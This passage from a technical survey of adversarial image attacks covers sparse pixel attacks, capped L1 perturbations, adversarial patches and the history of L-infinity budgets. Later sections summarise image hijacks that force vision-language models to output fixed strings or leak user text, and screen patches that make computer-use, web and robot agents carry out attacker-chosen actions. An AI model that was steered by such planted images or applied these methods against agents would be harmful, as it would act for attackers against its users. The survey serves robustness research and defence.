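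On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues measured an error of 95.8% for a ResNet-50 attacked with k = 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, including images the model already got wrong. PGD₀, a gradient attack, reached only 81.2% with the same number of pixels even though it had the model's weights, so it underestimated the error an attack could cause by at least 14.6 percentage points.

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD returns to using gradients. Like SAIF, it splits the perturbation into a mask and a set of changes, but its mask contains only zeros and ones. The attack keeps an adjustable score for each pixel, and the k highest-scoring pixels enter the mask. A pixel's score can therefore rise over many rounds before that pixel replaces another. Because choosing the top k has no useful gradient, the attack skips that operation when it calculates how to adjust the scores.

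The colour update involves a similar choice. The attack can use the exact gradient, which updates only the k selected pixels, or use the scores as a soft mask, which updates all pixels, including those that may enter the mask later. Neither version is always better. Whenever the mask stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack resets the scores to random values.

Zhong and Liu added these parts one by one, using a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 perturbations. PGD₀ without restarts left the model with 49.4% accuracy. Splitting the perturbation into a mask and changes weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the score map lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding the random resets lowered it to 18.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from better ways of choosing pixels.

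The main form of Sparse-PGD doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. By changing 20 pixels per image, it reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 93.9% to zero. Sparse-RS still does better against some models trained to resist attacks, so Zhong and Liu combine the two attacks in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack.

### Fixing the total change and lowering the cap

These experiments use different models, budgets and ways of counting, so it is hard to tell how much a cap weakens an attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) isolates the cap's effect by holding the total change fixed. Its attacker has an L1 budget B for the total change and a cap c on the change to each coordinate, but can change any number of pixels.

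The main experiments use B = 4 on CIFAR images and B = 20 on ImageNet. With a budget of 20, an attacker could move 20 coordinates across the full range from 0 to 1. If each coordinate can move by at most c = 4/255, the attacker has to change at least 1,275 coordinates to use the whole budget, or 0.85% of the coordinates in a 224 × 224 image.

Shirian and colleagues tested L-infinity caps of 64/255, 32/255, 16/255, 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255 with three existing attacks. APGD-L1 is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, SLIDE changes only the coordinates with the largest gradients at each step, and FMN-L1 searches for the smallest successful change. They ran each attack on six ordinarily trained models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gave 18 combinations of model and attack. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped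 success rate, counting only images the model had classified correctly before the attack.

All 18 combinations passed at a cap of 32/255 or less, and the median was 8/255. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Attack | Uncapped success | Tightest passing cap | Success at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 96.0% | 16/255 | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 90.8% | 32/255 | 88.6% |
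| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | APGD-L1 | 97.4% | 2/255 | 98.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 89.0% | 4/255 | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FMN-L1 | 89.7% | 8/255 | 88.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | SLIDE | 71.1% | 8/255 | 68.3% |

The 95% threshold is arbitrary, but lowering it to 90% left the median cap at 8/255. Raising it to 99% increased the median to 32/255, so keeping almost all of the success requires larger changes to individual pixels.

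A linear score suggests why the cap c on each coordinate weakens the attack so little. With a fixed total change B, the strongest attack changes the coordinates with the largest weights. If we ignore the limits at black and white, the score changes by B times the average absolute weight of the top B/c coordinates. Lowering c from 1 to 4/255 on ImageNet replaces the average of the top 20 weights with the average of the top 1,275. If this hardly weakens the attack, many coordinates probably matter almost as much as the top few. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough picture.

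The cap might also have made the perturbations look more spread out only because the attacks used less of their budget. To check, Shirian and colleagues measured the total change in each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same total. They estimated the number of changed coordinates by dividing the squared L1 size by the squared L2 size, which is exact when all changes are equal. For APGD-L1 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the median estimate was 1,770 coordinates with the cap and 215 without it, and the median largest change was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it. The uncapped reruns still succeeded on 97% of these images, so both concentrated and spread-out changes worked on nearly all of them.

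The capped images were also closer to the originals according to LPIPS and DISTS, which use neural networks to estimate visual difference, though no people judged the images. The median LPIPS and DISTS distances fell by 68% and 62% for APGD-L1 at 4/255, but by only 26% and 18% for SLIDE at 8/255.

Results were less uniform for models trained against attacks. For XCiT, a vision transformer trained against L-infinity perturbations, none of the caps kept 95% of APGD-L1's uncapped success rate on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. SLIDE did keep 95% of its uncapped rate, with a cap of 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 model and 4/255 on the ImageNet one. The training may have taught the model to withstand small changes spread over many coordinates, leaving large individual changes as the attacker's better option. That would explain the APGD-L1 results but not the SLIDE results.

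SLIDE's results need some caution because its capped runs also used a new projection instead of the original one used in the uncapped runs. Where success rates are low, a small number of images can decide whether a cap passes the 95% test. On a model trained against L1 perturbations, APGD-L1 succeeded on 8.65% of images without a cap and 8.35% at 32/255, so the outcome would depend on about 40 images out of 8,706.

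### Capping during the search and clipping afterwards

An attacker can enforce the per-pixel limit at every step of the search or clip the finished perturbation once. Both results respect the same limits, but only the first method lets the search compensate for the clipped change elsewhere in the image.

Suppose an attack step would change four coordinates by 30, 6, 5 and 4 pixel-value levels, but the total change may not exceed 13. The uncapped L1 projection subtracts 17 from each, stopping at zero, and leaves 13, 0, 0 and 0. With a cap of 4, the projection used by Shirian and colleagues subtracts 2 from each and then clips the results to 4, which gives 4, 4, 3 and 2, still a total of 13. Clipping the uncapped result to 4 instead gives 4, 0, 0 and 0, which leaves nine of the 13 levels unused.

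An actual attack finds the amount to subtract by repeatedly halving an interval, and it also keeps every colour valid. The next gradient is computed on an image that is already within the cap, so later steps can select coordinates where small changes work well.

Shirian and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,750 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18, B = 4 and a cap of 16/255. APGD-L1 succeeded on 92.2% of the images when the cap applied throughout the search and on 46.7% with clipping at the end. The success rate of FMN-L1 fell much further, from 91.9% to 3.8%. It searches for the smallest change that succeeds, so its perturbation probably only just crosses into the wrong class, and removing even a little of it restores the correct label.

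More than nine in ten images had a successful perturbation within these limits, but a researcher who tested FMN-L1 only by clipping would have concluded that the cap made the model almost completely safe.

### When a tighter cap raises success

Against ViT-B/16, an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. Every perturbation that meets a tight cap also meets a looser one, so a perfect attack would never do better under a tighter cap. The true uncapped success rate is therefore at least 78.8%, and the uncapped search did not find many of the perturbations that worked at 32/255.

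This also affects the 95% test. At 4/255, APGD-L1's success rate on this model was 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate found at any cap, so 4/255 would have failed the test if measured against that best rate. The results therefore show how much success a particular attack keeps, which can differ from how much the strongest possible attack would keep.

SAIF's comparison experiments include a similar case. With k = 100 coordinates, the targeted homotopy attack succeeded on 9.0% of Inception-v3 images under a cap of 100/255 and on none without a cap.

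Shirian and colleagues ran several checks to see how far weak searches might explain their findings:

- On 700 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, a single run of APGD-L1 succeeded on 88.7% without a cap and 92.7% at 64/255. After five runs, the rates were 92.4% and 94.4%, so extra searching halved the gap without closing it.
- On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they gave APGD-L1 five restarts instead of one and FMN-L1 500 steps instead of 100. At 16/255, the stronger versions kept 95.8% and 96.3% of their own uncapped success.
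- On 1,000 images with the same model, the L1 version of AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% without a cap. APGD-L1 reached 96.2% and FMN-L1 95.7%.

On the CIFAR-10 model, the uncapped baselines were therefore close to the best available, so the cap probably does weaken attacks only slightly. The transformer result is much less certain because nobody repeated these checks on that model.

### Why a small number of pixels is different

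In the capped L1 experiments, the attacker makes up for smaller changes by using more coordinates. A limit on k prevents this. Moving every coordinate of one pixel by 4/255 gives a total change of less than 0.05. Doing the same to 50 pixels gives only 2.4, far below the ImageNet budget of 20. Using the whole budget at that cap takes at least 425 pixels.

Even within Shirian and colleagues' L1 study, halving the budget B raised the tightest passing cap in 10 of the 18 combinations and left it unchanged in the other eight. For APGD-L1 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the cap rose from 4/255 to 16/255.

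With the number of coordinates, k, held fixed, SAIF succeeded much less often at a cap of 10/255 than at 100/255. With k = 200 on Inception-v3, its untargeted attack succeeded on every image both without a cap and at 100/255, but on only 10.2% at 10/255. Keeping the cap at 10/255 and raising k increased success to 52.4% at k = 500 and 100% at k = 3,000. ResNet-50 was easier to fool, but success at k = 200 still fell from 100% to 50.0% when the cap dropped from 100/255 to 10/255.

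Zhong and Liu saw the same pattern with a capped version of Sparse-PGD that places a fixed shape on the image. They tested an ordinary ResNet-34 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it had 83.0% accuracy without an attack. At a cap of 8/255, one version of the attack reduced accuracy to 47.2% with a circle of 208 pixels and to 3.8% with a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels. Raising the cap to 64/255 lowered accuracy much further with the circle, to 9.0%, but only slightly further with the letter, to 2.2%.

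The circle at 8/255 can change the image by a total of 19.6, almost the same as the ImageNet budget in the L1 study. Yet it fooled the model on only about 43% of the images the model had classified correctly, compared with 83.4% for SLIDE and 88.8% for FMN-L1 on the ResNet-50 at the same cap. The models and images differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but the L1 attacks could also choose coordinates anywhere in the image, while the circle could change only the pixels it covered.

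## Patch attacks, from visible stickers to faint image regions

A patch attacker has an easier search than a sparse attacker because the changed pixels must all lie in one region. Once the attacker has chosen the region, the allowed images form a convex set, so PGD can search it in small steps. The difficulty is usually in making one patch work in many situations, such as on different photographs, in different places or at different distances from the camera.

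### Optimising the picture inside a mask

The original patch attack, by Brown and colleagues, averages over these situations during the optimisation. They adapted expectation over transformation, a method that earlier researchers had used to make 3D-printed objects that fool classifiers from many angles. Let A(z, x, l, t) be the image x after the attacker rotates and resizes the picture z as t specifies and pastes it at position l. The attack then solves:

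max over z of the average, across x, l and t, of log P(target class | A(z, x, l, t))

Nobody can average over every photograph and position, so the attacker works with random samples.

1. Draw a batch of photographs, with a random position, size and angle for each.
2. Use a mask to paste the current patch into each one, and compute the loss.
3. Trace the loss back to the patch. A patch pixel lands in a different place in each photograph, so its gradient combines the gradients from all those places.
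4. Adjust the patch, clip its colours to the range from 0 to 1, and repeat.

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, used this method to make ten 50 × 50 patches for 224 × 224 photographs, each aimed at a different class. They rotated the patches by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted them by up to 68 pixels from the centre. They optimised each patch on only 20 photographs, going through them 5,000 times. To help the patches work on other models, they summed the loss over three networks. When they pasted the patches into 5,000 new photographs, those three networks still gave the intended class more often than the models not used in the optimisation.

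Brown and colleagues also describe a camouflaged patch that must stay within ε of a chosen starting picture. This L-infinity limit does not make the patch capped, because it is measured from the starting picture rather than from the scene the patch covers. A patch within 4/255 of a tie-dye pattern still replaces part of a wooden table with tie-dye. Brown and colleagues made their tie-dye patch by penalising the L2 distance from the pattern instead, and the patch kept much of its power to fool the classifier.

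### Universal patches and moving patches

Both universal and image-specific patches can be fixed or moving. A fixed patch always appears in the same place, whereas a moving patch must work at positions the attacker doesn't control.

A moving patch differs from a patch whose position the attacker chooses. Let S(z, l) be 1 if the picture z fools the model at position l, and 0 if it does not. Then:

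max over z of [average over l of S(z, l)] ≤ average over l of [max over z of S(z, l)] ≤ max over l and z of S(z, l)

The left side is the best success rate a single patch can achieve as its position varies. In the middle, the attacker learns the position first and designs a new patch for it, which cannot lower the success rate. On the right, the attacker also chooses the position. The first inequality also applies to universal patches, with photographs in place of positions.

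Brown and colleagues noted that their universal, targeted patches had to cover a much larger share of the image than the image-specific one-pixel attack, which changes 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and only has to cause some wrong label. Their patches still worked far better than pasting an ordinary picture of a toaster into the scene. They suggest that a classifier must give one label to an image that may contain several objects, so it learns to detect the most prominent one, and the patch exploits this by being more prominent than any real object.

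### Why a patch that works anywhere needs more area

Moving a patch can weaken its effect on the linear score from earlier. Suppose one patch coordinate can land on either of two image coordinates, with weights +0.01 and −0.01. To raise the score, the attacker needs a bright value at the first and a dark value at the second. A single value changes the score by opposite amounts at the two coordinates, so its average effect is zero.

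When a patch can appear in more positions, each of its coordinates affects the average score in proportion to the average of all the weights it may land on. If 100 weights have the same size but random signs, their average is typically about 8% of that size. A moving patch would then need roughly 12 times as many coordinates as a fixed patch to shift the average score by the same amount.

Real networks favour the attacker more than this. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so a shape that triggers a strong response in one corner often does so in another. A moving patch can use such shapes, but not fine details that work in only one place.

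### Three families compared on one vision-language model

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA with full-image changes, fixed patches and moving patches. LLaVA is a vision-language model, which reads an image and a text prompt and writes a reply. One goal was to make it return a fixed string whatever the user asked. A harder goal was to make it copy the user's text into a set template. The researchers optimised each image over many prompts, so the attacks were universal across prompts rather than across photographs. For the fixed string, they tested 1,000 new prompts and counted only exact matches.

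| Change allowed | Share of pixels | Fixed string | Copying into a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image, 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Full-image, 4/255 | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| Full-image, 8/255 | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| Full-image, 32/255 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Fixed patch, 40 × 40 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 60 × 60 | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed patch, 80 × 80 | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed patch, 100 × 100 | 20% | 100% | 92% |
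| Moving patch, 120 × 120 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 160 × 160 | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 × 200 | 80% | 99% | 36% |

All the patches were uncapped. The earlier linear estimate for a mid-grey image suggested that an uncapped patch of about 40 × 40 pixels would have the same effect as a full-image change of 4/255. LLaVA was somewhat harder to fool than this, since 40 × 40 patches never produced the fixed string and 60 × 60 patches nearly always did. The patch size needed could lie anywhere between the two.

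The smallest moving patch that worked measured 160 × 160 pixels, seven times the area of the smallest fixed patch that worked. Wherever it lands in a 224 × 224 image, it covers the central 96 × 96 pixels. A moving 120 × 120 patch, which failed, is certain to cover only the central 16 × 16.

Recognisable objects and text appeared in the moving patches during optimisation. These patches also kept working under heavy random noise and JPEG compression, which obscure fine detail. Both observations fit the idea that a moving patch relies on large shapes the model processes similarly in different places, although Bailey and colleagues did not test this directly.

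The template goal weakened the patches much more than the full-image attack at 4/255. A 60 × 60 fixed patch fell from 95% to 4% and a 160 × 160 moving patch from 98% to zero, while the full-image attack still reached 80%. The ranking of the attack families therefore depends on how demanding the attacker's goal is. The full-image attack's drop from 80% to 73% at the looser limit of 8/255 must come from an imperfect search.

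*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) repeated these attacks to test a defence. Without the defence, fixed patches 80 and 100 pixels wide produced the fixed string every time. Moving patches succeeded much less often, 48% of the time at a width of 320 pixels and 9% at 400. For the harder goal of leaking the user's text, the wider moving patch did better, with 42% success at 400 pixels and 0% at 320. Extra area should generally help an attacker, so this inconsistency probably reflects how hard moving patches are to optimise more than how robust the model is.

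### Capped patches on computer screens

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studied patches that are local and faint. It targeted computer-use agents, which take screenshots, pass them to a vision-language model and carry out the mouse and keyboard commands the model writes. An attacker may control one picture on the screen, such as a desktop background or an image in a social media post, but not the rest.

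With colours on the 8-bit scale from 0 to 255, the set of allowed changes is:

Δ = { δ : every entry is a whole number, δ is zero outside the region R, and no entry exceeds 25 in size }

This is a capped patch with ε = 25/255, or about 0.098. The whole-number condition matters because a screenshot cannot store fractions of a colour step. On a screenshot of 3,239 × 2,159 pixels, R was 1,000 × 1,000 pixels for the desktop, about one seventh of the screen, and 900 × 900 pixels for the social media post.

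On the desktop, the researchers reduced the limit towards the corners of the square to hide its edges, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255. Changes near the centre could still be much larger, so this average does not put the patch in the same category as full-image attacks limited to 3/255.

The agent shrinks the screenshot before the model reads it. If each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, shrinking cannot increase the largest change to any pixel value. So, apart from rounding, the patch still belongs to the full-image family at 25/255 when it reaches the model, and the earlier containment result applies.

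Aichberger and colleagues first optimised patches for a single user prompt and screenshot. When the model always chose its most likely next word, these patches worked every time on the original pair and on 57% to 100% of new prompts, depending on the setting and the harmful goal. They never worked on new screenshots, even though the patch stayed in the same place and only its surroundings changed.

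Optimising over 12 prompts and 12 screenshots at once removed this weakness. The new patches succeeded on every combination of unseen prompt and unseen screen under the same setting, and on 75% to 90% when the model chose its words with more randomness. They took more computation to produce, about 20,000 optimisation steps on the desktop instead of at most 600. When the software that labels buttons and text on the screen before the model sees it was changed, the patches still succeeded 40% to 98% of the time.

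These attacks did not transfer to new models. A patch optimised for three versions of the Llama 3.2 vision model worked on all three but had a 0% success rate on a fourth, even though it was the base version of one of the three. Bailey and colleagues also found 0% transfer between LLaVA and BLIP-2, in either direction, for fixed-string attacks. An image optimised jointly for LLaVA and a third model succeeded on 99.8% of prompts with LLaVA and 80.6% with the third model, but on none with BLIP-2.

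The perturbations had some effect on the unseen models. In Bailey and colleagues' joint experiment, BLIP-2's loss on the attacker's string fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. On the fourth Llama model, the attacker's text became slightly more likely. The attack succeeds only if the model outputs every word of a long string correctly, so a partial effect leaves the success rate at zero.

A fixed patch can depend heavily on its exact position. In *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a patch of 700 × 500 pixels on a web page produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 tests at the position used during optimisation, but failed in all 96 tests at eight nearby positions. Each pixel value in the patch can differ by at most 0.1255, or about 32/255, from the picture the patch started as. This limits the change to the page itself, as an L-infinity budget usually does, if the page would otherwise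 show that starting picture in the same place.

In the same experiments, the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. Across 600 cases on five models, each attacked with a patch optimised for that model, the models produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the harmful change to the computer took place in 20.3%. One model produced the text every time, but the harmful change never occurred. Aichberger and colleagues counted exact matches in the model's output, so their rates are more comparable to the 84.5% figure, although their target text already included commands in the form the agent executes.

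### Uncapped patches against robots

Robot-control models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Several recent attacks on them use patches with no cap on pixel changes. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises one universal patch at random positions, allows it any valid colour, and limits only its area. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also uses an uncapped patch, but makes it look like an ordinary picture with an image generator and aims to steer the robot towards a chosen action.

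Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, let the attacker see only the opening frames of a robot's task. The attacker must use those frames to design a single patch that works on all later frames. The abstract describes no cap on the patch's colours.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an uncapped 25 cm × 25 cm square patch in a robot simulator. They optimised it on one control model, FastWAM, to push its internal signals away from their normal values just before it chooses a movement. They then placed the patch under an object the robot had to handle and tried it on four other models. The table gives the share of tasks each robot completed with one of the two versions of the patch.

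| Control model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 50.00% |
| π₀ | 93.00% | 76.25% | 26.00% |

Here the attack did transfer to models it wasn't optimised on. A likely reason is that it only had to make the robot fail its task, which can happen in many ways, whereas the attacks on LLaVA and Llama needed one exact reply. On FastWAM, a random patch used as a control accounts for about half of the lost success, so part of the harm came simply from putting an unfamiliar square under the object. On LaWAM, almost all of the lost success came from the optimised pattern.

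The patch's position also mattered. At three other spots on the table, the optimised patch left FastWAM's success rate between 73% and 86%. A random patch under the object therefore lowered the success rate more than the optimised patch did at those spots.

The attacker could also move the patch to choose which object's handling to disrupt. In six tasks with two objects to handle, Liu, Lin and colleagues put the same patch under the second object. Across the five models, the robots completed 7 of 300 attempts. In 90% of the failures, they had handled the first object correctly, which suggests that the patch interfered mainly with the handling of the object above it.

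Even if its size in centimetres is limited, the square patch covers more pixels as a camera on the robot's wrist approaches the object. Proving a robot safe against this patch would therefore require a separate limit on how much of each image the patch can cover.

### When the stated budget does not settle the family

Some attacks combine replacement with a small added change, which makes it harder to tell whether they are capped. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into 49 equal cells and attacks up to four of them, about 8% of the image. The attacker sees only the model's written replies. The method blanks out each cell in turn, measures how much the reply changes, and starts the attack with the cell that changed it most.

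Ai and colleagues state a limit of ε = 16/255 for most experiments, but their method first replaces a chosen cell with random noise, which usually differs from the original pixels by far more than that. The limit may apply only to later adjustments. The finished change stays within 16/255 of the original image only if the method also clips the noise to that range. Full-image noise at 16/255 performed worse in their tests, but the two attacks may not have had the same budget.

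Ai and colleagues measured how close the models' replies came in meaning to a target text, with 1 for an exact match. On one image collection, blank cells gave scores of 0.46 to 0.48 on three models and optimised cells gave 0.84 to 0.87, so hiding the cells does not explain the result. A universal version, with the same pattern for all images, needed more queries and scored lower because the most sensitive cells differ from image to image.

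*MIRAGE* (2026) attacks agents that browse the web. It uses an image generator to replace the picture in one region of a page, then changes the darkest 30% of the new picture's pixels, where people are less likely to notice. The second step is sparse, but the attack as a whole is still a patch because the entire region may differ from the original page. A small ε on the dark pixels would not limit the total change, since the generated picture can already be far from the one it replaced.

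## How budgets such as 4/255 are chosen

The attacks described so far used L-infinity budgets from well under one colour step to 100/255, while RobustBench fixes 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The papers these numbers come from gave few reasons for them, and the reasons vary between datasets. Many later papers copied the values.

### The first budgets

Goodfellow and colleagues used three budgets in 2014 and explained two of them. In their ImageNet example, a change of 0.007 per coordinate alters the label assigned by GoogLeNet, an early deep classifier. This budget corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image on that network's input scale. For MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they used 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range. They expected a classifier to cope with changes of this size because MNIST pixels record little more than "ink"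 or "no ink", and they noted that people read the altered digits without difficulty. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 and gave no reason. That figure is hard to compare with later ones because they had rescaled the images first.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried budgets from 2/255 to 128/255 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At the top of this range, the one-step attack made images unrecognisable to people. They used budgets of 16/255 or less in their remaining experiments because such changes are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)" and because attacks within that limit caused many errors. They supported the claim about perception with example images and did not test it on human observers.

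*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* applied adversarial training to ImageNet. Training at one fixed budget made the network robust only at that budget, so the paper used a random budget of up to 16/255 for each training image. The tests used budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, which recur in later papers. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) used the same maximum of 16/255 for the smaller images of CIFAR-10, and 0.3 for MNIST.

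Mądry and colleagues chose 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and both became standard. They write in their main text that the set of permitted perturbations should capture "perceptual similarity" and that finding better measures of it is important future work. They do not explain why they chose these limits.

### How ImageNet moved from 16/255 to 4/255

Early adversarial training on ImageNet mostly aimed to stop targeted attacks. In one such attempt in 2018, at 16/255, the model kept only 3.1% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) instead trained against untargeted attacks, which are harder to defend against. Their paper, *Adversarial Training for Free!*, gives this difficulty as the reason researchers typically use smaller budgets.

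"Adversarial Training for Free!" uses 2/255 for its main ImageNet results, and that budget was already enough to reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about 0.05%. The paper uses 4/255 to compare training methods and network sizes but gives no reason for choosing 4. Its method trains on each batch several times in a row and uses each gradient calculation to update both the network and the perturbation, which made ImageNet experiments possible on a single workstation with four GPUs.

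For a while, papers used different budgets. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reported ImageNet results at both 4/255 and 16/255. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) used 4/255, following the settings of Shafahi and colleagues. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gave its headline ImageNet result at 2/255. RobustBench then adopted 4/255. Croce and colleagues took its thresholds from earlier papers, which they say chose values at which the true label should stay the same. The reason given at the time for the ImageNet threshold was the difficulty of the task.

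*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured changes with norms such as L2 or L-infinity. Half of the 27 used these norms because other papers had. Another 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

### Invisibility

If a budget is meant to keep changes invisible, changes of equal norm should look about equally faint. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples where they don't. A slight rotation is almost impossible to see but produces a large distance under every norm, because pixels beside an edge may jump from dark to light. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while the measured distance stays small.

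Experiments with people support the same conclusion. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ran a behavioural study of the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, which Shirian and colleagues cite as showing that closeness in a norm is not the same as perceptual similarity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* extended the test to the full range from L0 to L-infinity. None of these norms fitted human judgements, and neither did several alternatives, including a standard structural similarity index and distances inside a deep network.

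In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 volunteers saw original pictures from CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, each next to up to 20 altered versions that all fooled a classifier. They picked the five versions closest to each original. The volunteers largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from the ranking by L1 distance.

These findings weaken the case for using norms to measure visibility, but they don't rule out invisibility as a reason for a small budget. Even if a norm ranks larger changes badly, a tight enough limit on it can keep every allowed change invisible. Defending 4/255 or 8/255 on this ground would require data on how often people notice changes of that size, which a similarity ranking doesn't provide.

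Software may detect changes that people miss. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors caught nearly all AutoAttack images made at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while other attacks with similar success were much harder to detect. It calls the budget unrealistically strong for this reason. For the MNIST budgets, Goodfellow and colleagues asked only that people could still read the digits, not that the changes be invisible.

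### Colour steps

The 8-bit argument is more precise but supports only a tiny budget. An 8-bit file stores pixel values in steps of 1/255 and discards finer detail, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step. Rounding the image for storage removes any change of less than half a step, but it preserves a change of 4/255, which is four full steps.

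In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 20-step PGD. Even a budget of 1/255 reduced its accuracy from 95.1% to 57.9%. This shows how sensitive the network is, but it gives no reason to set the budget at 4/255 or 8/255.

Budgets in whole steps of 1/255 are practical because an attacker can save an 8-bit image that uses the full budget. The MNIST budget of 0.3 equals 76.5 steps, so a saved 8-bit image can use only 76.

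### Keeping the true label

RobustBench states that permitted changes should not alter an image's true label, which puts an upper limit on ε. If the largest difference between two images from different classes at any coordinate is D, their average differs from each by at most D/2. When ε is at least D/2, the average is a permitted change of both images, so any label a classifier gives it will be wrong for at least one of them. Perfect robustness at ε therefore requires every pair of images from different classes to differ by more than 2ε in at least one coordinate.

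Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can be robust. Mądry and colleagues cited this in criticising an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That paper used only a one-step attack, which evidently did not find the grey image.

The L-infinity distance between classes can set an upper limit on the budget, but it cannot justify a particular value below that limit. This distance depends only on the coordinate that differs most, so two otherwise identical pictures can be far apart because of one pixel. It is also measured only between images in the dataset, and a person might see a different object in an altered picture long before it comes close to any real example of the other class.

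*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines budgets large enough to change an image's true label. It distinguishes sensitivity errors, where the model's answer changes but the true label stays the same, from invariance errors, where the true label changes but the model keeps its old answer. If a permitted change turns a 3 into something people read as an 8, the standard test still counts "3" as correct. Training for robustness at such a budget makes invariance errors more likely, and supposedly robust classifiers had a high error rate when their answers were compared with human labels for the altered images.

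Whether a change preserves the label also depends on how narrow the classes are. ImageNet has separate classes for breeds of sled dog, whereas CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs. Turning one breed into another might take a smaller change than turning a dog into a lorry, which could justify a smaller budget for ImageNet, though Croce and colleagues do not make this argument.

### What networks can learn

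The difficulty of training explains the choice of budgets better than any property of human vision. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at every budget from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and training failed above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable because the distortion is then clearly visible, but a network can in principle learn to handle visible distortion, so visibility does not fully explain the failure.

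On ImageNet, accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained with the method of Shafahi and colleagues and tested each time at the same budget used in training.

| Budget | Unaltered images | 10-step PGD | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 68.4% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| 4/255 | 63.4% | 33.2% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 52.1% | 19.5% | 12.9% |

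At 8/255, this method would have had little robustness to measure. The benchmark would also have needed a stronger attack, because 10 steps of PGD gave nearly the same result as 50 at the two smaller budgets but overstated accuracy by 6.5 points at 8/255.

The largest budget that models can be trained to resist rises as methods improve. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same label, while larger ones learned to resist the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) proposes starting from a network trained at a smaller budget and continuing for five epochs at the larger one. A budget chosen because current models can just about handle it therefore reflects the training methods of the time and is little guide to what an attacker can do.

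A good reason to keep a standard budget is that it makes results comparable. Two defences are hard to rank if one was tested at 4/255 and the other at 5/255, while RobustBench could compare dozens of models under one limit. Any agreed number would serve this purpose. Researchers can also test a second value alongside the standard one. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 in its main experiments and reports the same overall trends in a repeat at 8/255.

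### The same ε at a higher resolution

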